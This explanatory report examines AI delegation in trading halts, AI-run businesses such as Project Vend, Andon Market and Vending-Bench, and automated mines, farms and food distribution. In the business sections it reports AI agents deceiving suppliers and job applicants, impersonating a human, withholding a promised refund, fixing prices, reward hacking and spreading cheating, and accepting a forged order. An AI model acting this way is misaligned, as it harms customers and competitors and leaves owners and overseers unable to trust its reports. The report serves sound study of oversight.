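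Market-wide circuit breakers halted US stock trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. US exchanges and their industry advisers reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time the S&P 500 had fallen 7% | Change by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
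| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But it couldn't know what would have happened without them, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A breaker gives people time to think, but it doesn't remove their reasons for selling. In this case investors had real reasons to sell, so strong on 16 March that the market hit the limit one second after it opened.

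The main benefit of a trading halt may be that it removes AI traders' head start over people. In the run-or-stay model, a halt that leaves AI with the same 60% chance of escape as people lowers the threshold for a crisis from 0.50 to 0.30, even if every investor is an AI. Five seconds is hardly long enough for this, since a person can't read much in that time, but 15 minutes might be. But traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and AI would do so faster than people.

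Halting only one market can also make prices fall faster in others, because traders who can't sell in the halted market may sell elsewhere. The Bank of England found that pauses on a Chicago futures exchange may have amplified a sudden crash of the pound in October 2016, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. Because of this risk, US stock and futures exchanges coordinate their daytime halts, as CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes.

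Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that circuit breakers will contain AI as well as they have contained simpler programs, because an AI system might anticipate the halt and plan its trades across several markets to get around it. They don't give an example of an AI doing this. A stronger objection is that circuit breakers can't stop a bank's depositors from withdrawing money or its lenders from refusing to renew their loans. A run of that kind can bring down a bank while the stock market is closed.

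### Should central banks use AI as well?

A central bank that knew how AI traders would react to a shock could prepare for their reaction. The Bank of England has run exercises in which financial firms say how they would respond to an imaginary crisis, learn what the others would do, and respond again. Breeden expects AI to transform such exercises. She suggests a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system, and asks whether public policy objectives could be built into trading agents' goals. She also raises the possibility of a kill switch for the whole market, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

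Danielsson and Uthemann propose connecting a central bank's AI directly to the banks' AI systems. The central bank's AI could query them on how they would respond to a planned rescue, add up the answers, send back the result and repeat this as often as necessary. This would be faster and cheaper than asking people. But the answers are useful only if the systems would respond the same way in a real crisis. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests, and a bank might also not want its regulator to know its plans.

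Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend in a crisis, which may take too long if AI traders can start one within minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend lending facilities that activate "without human intervention" once prices have fallen by a set amount.

Such a promise could prevent a run from starting. In the example where everyone knows that the system will fail if 40% of investors leave, investors run only because they expect others to. If they are certain that the central bank will lend enough to keep the system going, staying earns £1 whatever the others do, and nobody has a reason to run. Deposit insurance works in a similar way, and the central bank might never have to lend if investors believe its promise.

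One objection is that this delegates the authorities' decisions too, though how serious that is depends on what they hand over. If the rule is to lend when prices fall by 10%, officials have made the decision in advance and can read, debate and change it, but they can't judge each case as it happens. In the 2010 flash crash, such a rule could have committed public money in response to a fall that reversed within the hour. A price trigger also can't distinguish a sound bank that is short of cash from one that is bankrupt, and banks that are sure of a rescue may take more risks.

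Letting an AI judge whether and how much to lend would be a much larger step and would expose the central bank to wrong-way risk. Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably partner with private companies rather than build their own systems. In that case, the central bank and the banks it is trying to rescue might rely on the same supplier.

A central bank could limit automatic lending to a fixed sum, enough to last until officials can meet, and let them decide on any further lending. The sum would be hard to choose. If traders think it is too small to stop a run, they will run anyway, but the larger it is, the more public money the central bank commits before anyone has looked at what is happening.

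## What happens when AI manages a company?

Banks usually hand over one kind of decision at a time, such as which loans to approve, but a company can hand over much more. The smallest step is to have AI advise managers, who still make the decisions. A larger one is to let AI agents run a function, such as purchasing or customer service, with a budget and targets that managers set. The largest is to let AI set the company's goals and divide up its money. An agent that runs purchasing can overpay for paper, but one that controls the budget could also close the department that would have caught the overpayment. A company can take any of these steps even if the law doesn't let an AI be a director, because agents can prepare decisions for its human directors to sign.

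Some firms already let agents run a large project. Two founders in Helsinki have an AI agent spending about $500,000 on an automated biotech laboratory, according to Head Topics' *AI Agents Build Biotech Labs as Start-Ups Shrink to Single Operators*. The agent buys the instruments and tells human contractors how to install them. In the best-known trials, agents have run whole small businesses, but people still set the goal of making a profit and decided how much money to put in.

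### Who holds the money and who gives the orders

Most of the real businesses in these trials belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems by having them run shops and vending machines. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive, while sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers.

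The lead agent can usually spend money without asking for approval, but only what its owners have put in the account. It also assigns work to people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions for the machines and could pay Andon Labs to restock them.

An AI that manages a company largely determines what reaches the owner. One such AI manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Andon Market in the AI's name, the AI makes dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and schedules, mostly without human input. It asks "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is uncertain about strategy.

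The agent itself judges which questions are strategic. Boards face the same problem with human chief executives, but they can also talk to the finance director or hear complaints from staff. If the finance director is a sub-agent that answers to the lead agent, the owner may have only the bank balance and the logs. Andon Labs monitors its agents' interactions closely because that is the purpose of the experiment, but someone who bought such a system to save time probably wouldn't.

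### From a simulated car company to an office fridge

An early test of AI as a chief executive, *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024), compared 344 people with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a game about running a car company. GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner, because it handled sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand, badly.

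The first well-documented trial with real customers took place in spring 2025, when Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs did the physical work and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler. The agent's e-mails therefore never left the experiment, and people handled every order.

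The shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When one of them questioned the discounts, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, the AI described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees told it this was impossible, it sent many alarmed e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then settled on the false explanation that someone had modified it for April Fool's Day, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode.

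The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and that the business expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses largely disappeared. The agent still could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

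Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite this agent. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so the second was a poor check on the first and helped less than the checklists did.

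People stepped in several times. Both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and an employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone. After a muddled vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir now held the job, and the project's overseers had to give it back to the agent they had chosen.

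Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to Futurism, the agent in their newsroom started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business was soon ruined. The reporters also forged a document in which the board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the AI chief executive accepted it. A human manager might have phoned a board member to check. If an agent takes orders as text and can't verify who sent them, anyone who writes a convincing message may gain effective control of the company.

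### A simulated year of business

Experiments in real shops are slow and no two shops are alike, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. Its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs. The model starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. It also has to cope with disruptions and with suppliers that work against it, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. People set the rules beforehand and make none of the business decisions.

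The first three scores below come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the others from Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026.

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

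The difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 is well within the margin of error, but the overall improvement exceeds it. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000, so there is still plenty of room to improve.

### A shop, a café and 15 websites

Andon Market, a shop that opened in April 2026, is a much harder test. *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (Observer, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, which includes books, candles and games, and recruited contractors and two full-time workers. In phone interviews it didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that saying so would put off good candidates.

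In May, Luna estimated the shop's costs at about $14,300 a month and its revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That is a loss of about $8,000 a month, though part of that was probably setup costs. At this rate the money will run out in spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends, and Andon Labs will have to decide, without any agent having a say, whether to put in more.

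Andon Labs also kept control over employment by employing the workers itself and guaranteeing their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the worker's wages, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which summarises a Bloomberg report. They also persuaded Luna to change its staffing after it had scheduled too few workers for busy weekends.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. News reports in August said that Luna had fired the worker. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness only with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether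 the worker was still a good fit. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

It is unclear how much Luna decides. The post in its name describes most decisions as its own, while SFGate's reporter thought people had to rubber-stamp all of them. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back room because he would have to leave the shop unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. Carson still considers Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

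His judgement protects the shop from Luna's mistakes, and staff also caught an AI manager's mistakes at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give priority to a human, and nobody on the staff was in a position to catch this. The café lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before GPT took over, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

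The newest trial used much stronger models and gave them more freedom. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and 77 hours to make a profit. The models chose what to sell, but had to follow rules set by people, including easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results of all 15 businesses, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the models ran them.

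| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. That proves little about whether they could have succeeded, since few businesses make a profit in their first three days. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its most successful products were funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, which suggests it could find things people would pay for.

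Astra, the supposed winner, sold nothing, and a model that left all five accounts untouched would have beaten it. Astra spent little on advertising and wouldn't agree to websites' terms for its businesses. It asked people for help 21 times, although the trial was meant to run without human help. It also applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served.

### Bad managers, and good managers with the wrong goal

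An AI agent can fail its owner through incompetence, for example by ordering eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It can also be good at achieving something the owner doesn't want. Better models should reduce the first problem, but they may make the second worse.

A more capable AI manager can help or harm a company's owner, depending on how well its aims match hers. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, an owner who is informed about 10% of decisions gets a return of 0.1B + 0.9eαB, where B is her return from her own preferred option, e is how often the agent is informed and α is how closely its aims match hers. If a better AI model raises e from 0.5 to 0.9 and α is 0.5, her return rises from 0.33B to 0.51B. Aghion and Tirole keep α above zero, but if it were −0.5, meaning that the agent's favourite option harms her, the better model would lower her return from −0.13B to −0.31B. She would stop approving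 its proposals if she knew this, but she may not find out.

In the real trials, the AI mostly failed through incompetence, which was easy to see because the businesses lost money. The clearest examples of an AI pursuing the wrong goal come from the simulation, where it scored well. Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than its rivals partly by agreeing to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then not paying, reasoning that "every dollar matters". When several models ran competing machines, it arranged with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. An owner who looked only at the balance would have been pleased with these results, at least until customers complained or a competition authority got in touch.

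The agent was pursuing the goal it was given. Andon Labs scores the models on money alone, which leaves out things nearly every owner cares about, such as staying within the law. Astra lost the least by selling nothing, a harmless example of the same problem. Researchers have also found that models sometimes deceive the people overseeing them, so an owner can't always rely on an agent's account of its own conduct.

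Later models don't show a simple trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. It also made less money, so an owner choosing by profit would have kept the older, less scrupulous model.

The bad behaviour returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a contest between models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The article credits Claude Opus 5 with the highest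 balance, but the figure it gives is that model's solo score. TechFeed puts GPT-5.6 Sol first in the contest, with about $7,400.

Some of the newest models behave better in other tests. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models pass a task's check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the trial of 15 businesses, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini 4 Neon made up two. So a more capable model isn't necessarily less honest. But Gray Swan warns, in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances a day would cheat about four times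 every five days.

The two problems can also be hard to tell apart. Claudius gave away metal cubes, which looks like incompetence. Anthropic suspects that Claudius did this because it was trained to be helpful and so treated customers as a friend would. If so, it was pursuing the customers' approval at the owner's expense, and a cleverer agent with the same inclination might find better ways to please them. One way to find out is to upgrade the model without changing its instructions. Anthropic changed both in the second phase, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

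### Errors that don't show up in the accounts

An AI manager's mistakes don't always show up in the bank balance either. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 fields of work, including computer code and musical notation. Each edit was paired with a later instruction to undo it, so a model that made no errors would have ended up with the original document. By the end, even the best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Most of the damage came from occasional severe errors that the models didn't mention.

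Small losses add up quickly when an agent keeps working on its own output. If each edit preserves 99% of a document, 74% is left after 30 edits. A person who checked any one edit would see almost no change. Newer models have since overtaken the best ones in the study and may do better. But a company's contracts, price lists and staff rules all go through many edits, and if agents make every edit, there may be nobody who remembers what the originals said.

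### When every department is an agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on what happens when AI agents can see one another cheat. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

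Suppose a company has ten departments, each run by an agent that can see the others' work. The sales agent has to sign 50 customers this month, so it counts some people who have only asked for a brochure. The finance agent accepts the figures. The purchasing agent, which has a savings target, sees the false sales records and records discounts that no supplier has offered. If each agent had a 2% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 18%. If 44% of the agents that saw the cheating then cheated too, that would add about four of the other nine departments.

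Approving agents one at a time is therefore risky. Each of the ten could pass a test on its own and still cheat when working with the others, much as the banks in an earlier example could each look sound while sharing one flawed credit model. An auditing agent might not help, because it would have to look at the cheating to report it, and in Vaid's experiments even a rejected cheat gave the others the idea. If the auditor ran on the same model as the other agents, it could also share their blind spots, as Project Vend's chief executive did.

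People copy their colleagues' cheating too, and companies have had sales scandals without any AI. But a human workforce usually includes someone like Carson, who ignores an instruction that makes no sense to him, or an employee who has heard of the onion law. The agents in Vaid's study weren't running a company, where some checks come from outside. If a sales agent invents 20 customers, no payments will arrive from them, and a person who compares the sales figures with the bank statement will find the gap.

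## How could people lose control of mines, farms and food supply?

People at a mine usually notice at once when a truck goes the wrong way, while a false entry in a sales ledger can go unnoticed for months. They also have more time to react than traders do. In the 45 minutes that Knight Capital took to stop its trading program, a mining truck might deliver two loads of ore. But a truck can kill someone, and that can't be reversed the way exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 flash crash.

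Stopping a truck usually makes it safe, but the stoppage can do a lot of harm further along the supply chain. A processing plant runs out of ore, milk spoils, and chickens in a closed shed can die within hours if the ventilation fails. People may therefore have a stop button but be unable to use it without causing serious harm. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this corresponds to a high value of c, the cost of reversing a subordinate's decision.

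### How driverless haul trucks work

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. A year earlier, Mining Technology put the total at 3,832 and expected it to reach close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The 2026 count includes trucks that are equipped to run without a driver but may not do so yet.

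Before any driverless truck moves, a worker called a builder draws the mine's roads, loading spots and dumping spots on a digital map. Dispatch software then sends each truck to a digger, then to a crusher or waste heap, scheduling the trips to keep both trucks and diggers busy. The control system assigns the truck a stretch of road. An onboard computer steers along it using satellite positioning, sets the speed, and brakes if the sensors detect something ahead.

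People need permission to enter the area where the driverless trucks work. Water carts, bulldozers and light vehicles in the area broadcast their positions, and screens in their cabs show where the trucks are about to go. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. Controllers watch the fleet from the mine or from a remote operations centre, which may be in a distant city. They close roads, deal with alarms and send people out to recover trucks that have stopped.

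Most of this automation uses fixed rules and calculation rather than AI that learns or reasons. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in four countries for a US government safety institute. Their *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023) cites research at one mine where the trucks couldn't distinguish tumbleweed from a vehicle. The trucks also couldn't detect a wet road, so people had to lower the speed limit when it rained. Underground, an operator often fills a loader's bucket by remote control, and the machine then drives itself to the dumping point and back.

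Mines are starting to use language models in their control rooms. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype that the mining company Eramet tested with a few dispatchers at a working mine from April to June 2026. When a dispatcher asks, for example, why output fell last week, one AI agent splits up the question and others search the records of truck trips and breakdowns. Four logged answers took between 70 and 130 seconds each, so the mine's older control systems still handle anything urgent.

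Eramet can set its agents to suggest actions, to act once a dispatcher approves, or to carry out certain reversible actions on their own. The design includes a separate check against safety rules, which isn't running yet. For now, whether a dangerous decision reaches a person depends on the setting someone chose. The trial measured the system's cost, about 36 cents a question, but it had no comparison group and nobody graded the answers, so it can't show whether dispatchers should trust them.

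### Fewer accidents, and some new ones

Driverless trucks have a good safety record. Rio Tinto's figures, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce, show 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at the others. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which the mine brought in driverless trucks, a drop that location can't explain.

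A more recent but less specific figure covers all of BHP, where injuries with the potential to be very serious were 20% less frequent in the second half of 2025 than in the previous six months, according to Safe to Work. BHP credits automation along with better engineering and hazard detection. It now runs driverless trucks and drills at scale at Escondida, its copper mine in Chile.

The accidents that remain often happen when driverless machines work near people. Western Australia's regulator published summaries of 61 incidents with automated mining equipment between 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a human driver crossed a driverless truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a 2014 collision at an open-pit mine, where a driverless truck turned into a loop that was in the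 control system but not marked on the ground. The truck hit a water cart and slightly injured the cart's driver.

An accident can also happen when every component works as designed. In 2019, two trucks lost their connection and stopped, and two workers went to drive them away. Light vehicles nearby were also keeping the trucks stopped. When someone deactivated those vehicles in the system, both trucks began to move, one with a worker in the cab and the other as a worker was about to climb aboard. Nobody was hurt. The workers had formal authority over the trucks but had mistaken a pause for a shutdown.

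Having a person supervise machines doesn't help if she is watching something else. Also in 2019, a trainee at a coal mine in New South Wales was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. While the trainee looked for a fault in one, another reversed into an excavator and kept pushing for about 14 seconds. That was long enough to press a stop button, but the bulldozer appeared only in a small picture at the side of the screen.

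### Farm machines and food orders

Farms have adopted some of mining's methods. Australia's main code for autonomous farm machinery, Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), acknowledges the state mining code as a source, and manufacturers including John Deere and Kubota contributed to it. But a farm is harder to close off than a mine, because a public road may run through it and a family may live on it.

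Many tractors already steer themselves by satellite guidance while a driver sits in the cab. In 2022, John Deere announced one that works with no one in the cab. The farmer takes it to the field, sets up the job and starts it from a phone. The tractor follows a planned path inside a mapped boundary. A neural network, a kind of AI that learns from examples, checks the camera images to see whether the way is clear. If the tractor stops, the farmer can look at the images and decide what to do.

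Other farm software chooses how much to plant, spray or feed. A sprayer with cameras can pick out weeds and spray only those. Planting software can use past yields and soil data to suggest more seed for one part of a field than another. On a dairy farm, a feeding robot may follow a fixed rule, measuring the feed left in front of the cows and bringing more when it falls below a set height.

In food distribution, AI mostly forecasts sales. Ordering software predicts how much of each product a shop will sell before the next delivery, adds some spare stock, and subtracts what the shop already has. If the forecast is 400 cartons of milk, the spare stock is 100 and the shop has 150, the software orders 350. Routing software then groups orders into lorry loads and works out a short route.

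The work typically divides as follows, although products differ.

| Task | What AI does | What fixed rules or calculations do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauling ore | Little so far | Assign trucks, steer, brake | Draw the map, set speed limits in rain, recover trucks |
| Driving a tractor | Recognises obstacles | Follow the path, stay inside the boundary | Choose the job, check unclear obstacles |
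| Spraying | Tells weeds from crops | Open the nozzle over a weed | Choose the chemical and the day |
| Planting | Estimates the best seed rate | Adjust the planter from a map | Approve the map |
| Feeding cows | Sometimes estimates appetite | Mix and deliver feed at a set level | Set the diet |
| Ordering food | Forecasts sales | Calculate the order | Handle promotions and shortages |
| Routing lorries | Predicts journey times | Find a short route | Load, drive, change the route |

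People can correct some of these decisions much faster than others. A farmer may see within a couple of weeks that a sprayer missed the weeds, but a poor seed rate may show up only at harvest, when it is too late to plant again. If she followed the software across the whole farm, she has nothing to compare the result with. Leaving a few strips at the old rate would give her a comparison.

Ordering software's mistakes can distort the sales data it relies on, which makes them hard to detect. If a shop runs out of milk at noon, it records only half a day's sales. If the software treats this as weak demand, it will order less next time, and the shop will run out again. A manager could spot the problem by looking at the shelf, but nobody can do that for a large distributor's whole range. United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods, handles about 250,000 products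 for 30,000 customer locations, according to CyberScoop.

### When the systems stopped

Four incidents illustrate how much food producers and other businesses depend on software. Two were cyberattacks, one was a software fault, and in the fourth somebody locked stolen machines. AI did not take control in any of them.

| Incident | Disruption | Losses | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack on the meat company JBS, 2021 | About four days, with plants closed in the US and Australia | Under a day's production, according to JBS, and an $11 million ransom | Very little at the closed plants |
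| Remote locking of farm machines stolen in Ukraine, 2022 | No known end | Thieves lost the use of machines worth nearly $5 million | None, although they could still sell parts |
| Faulty update from CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but some firms needed days to recover | About $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, by one insurance firm's estimate | Some, such as handwritten boarding passes |
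| Cyberattack on UNFI, 2025 | About ten days without the main ordering platform, three weeks to restore core systems | $350–400 million in sales | Partial deliveries, at extra cost |

UNFI's case provides the most evidence about manual fallback. The company discovered the intruders on 5 June 2025 and took some of its systems offline to contain them. Shelves emptied at Whole Foods and elsewhere. According to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics (2025), UNFI's order-filling systems were halted for almost ten days. On 13 June, before the halt ended, UNFI (2025) reported that the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving, with manual workarounds where necessary.

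The losses suggest how much the workarounds achieved. UNFI expected annual sales of about $31.7 billion, according to Claims Journal (2025), or $87 million a day. Ten days without any sales would therefore have cost it about $870 million, more than twice what it lost. Some of the difference comes from systems that never went down or came back early, not from the staff's workarounds. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that the extra labour, spoilage and inefficiency of working by hand cost $20 million. That is a modest price for keeping even a quarter of the deliveries going. UNFI also expected its insurance to be adequate, but insurance could not replace the food missing from shops.

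Recovery can take longer than it did at UNFI. British shoppers couldn't order from Marks & Spencer's website for more than six weeks after an attack that spring, according to Fortune (2025). JBS recovered faster because it had working backups. It paid the ransom even though most of its plants were already running again.

The other two incidents concern who can change the software in a machine. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file straight to customers' computers. Even customers who had chosen to delay its new software versions received the file, because it came through a separate channel. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

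Russian troops reportedly took 27 machines from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them to Chechnya, where they turned out to be locked. Remote control helped the dealer in this case, but it also makes farmers depend on whoever runs the computer that controls their tractors, and leaves them exposed if someone else breaks into it at harvest time.

### How manual fallback wears away

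An automated mine can lose its ability to work by hand gradually, without anyone deciding to give up manual haulage. Suppose a mine runs 25 trucks around the clock with four crews, which takes 100 drivers. It then automates the trucks and finds other jobs for all the drivers. If 15% of them leave each year and the mine trains no new ones, 44 will remain after five years, enough to run 11 trucks. After ten years there will be 20, enough for five trucks.

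The example is invented. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that mining companies generally reported moving people to new roles rather than dismissing them. That slows the loss of staff, but drivers who don't drive get out of practice. In 2018, a worker had to move an autonomous truck manually, and the truck rolled into another vehicle after the worker parked it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think fading skill may have been the cause.

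A mine with automated trucks can be short of controllers to supervise them as well as people who can drive them. Companies struggle to recruit and keep controllers, so those who remain work harder and burn out. One controller described looking after about 25 trucks with one builder to help. Research in several control rooms found controllers who went up to six hours without a break, sometimes because nobody could take over.

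Better software can also shrink the spare stock that gives people time to respond. Shops hold spare stock largely because their forecasts are wrong. Suppose a shop sells 100 cartons of milk a day and keeps 100 spare. If AI halves its forecasting errors, the shop can keep 50 spare without running out any more often. It wastes less milk, but if the ordering system fails, staff have half a day rather than a day to arrange deliveries by phone, and neither would have been enough to cover UNFI's outage.

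Suppliers decide what goes into mines' software. Mines told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that they put considerable effort into testing each update before installing it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. At one site, a software error let a controller bypass a safety lock and tip a load at a closed crusher. Changing supplier is difficult when a mine has bought trucks, sensors and control software that work together. Banks have a similar problem with their AI suppliers, but they can switch without replacing a fleet of 200-tonne trucks. Mines also have few manufacturers to choose from, as GlobalData finds that six made more than 90% of the trucks whose brand it knows.

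Some operators keep their manual skills. At an Australian underground coal mine, miners take turns between the surface control room and the coal face, so they keep practising both jobs. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that further automation will leave fewer underground jobs to rotate through. UNFI's staff also filled some orders by hand, even though distributors have relied on software for decades.

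A manual fallback isn't always worth keeping, however. Putting people back into haul trucks would expose them to the dangers that automation removed, and they would be out of practice. Ore doesn't rot, so a mine with enough money and stockpiled ore may do better to wait a week for repairs. A dairy farm can't wait a week to milk its cows, and a shop that sells fresh food can't wait much longer. The case for paying people to stay in practice is therefore strongest in food, even though the most advanced automation is in mining.

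### Western Australia's rules for driverless mining

The best-known safety rules for these machines are in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum. It was the first code of its kind, and according to the department, an international industry group later chose it as the basis for global guidelines. Mines don't have to follow the code if they can meet the same standard another way, but courts can use it as evidence of what a company should have known. A newer safety law took effect in March 2022, but ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a government listing, still recommends the code as a way to meet current duties.

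Much of the guidance on driverless mining machines concerns keeping or regaining control. If part of the system fails, the machines should shut down to a safe condition. Mines should separate the machines from people where possible and control who enters their area. Emergency procedures should allow staff to isolate all or part of that area and shut the machines down, and mines should rehearse their emergency plans with everyone on site. Only authorised people should be able to change the software, and each change needs approval, a record and a test afterwards.

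These rules address the accidents described above. A mine that properly checked every change to its digital map would probably have noticed that a turning loop was missing on the ground. But the code doesn't apply to remote operations centres, where more and more controllers work. Under the code, mines should consider how people respond to warnings, but it doesn't limit how many trucks one person may supervise.

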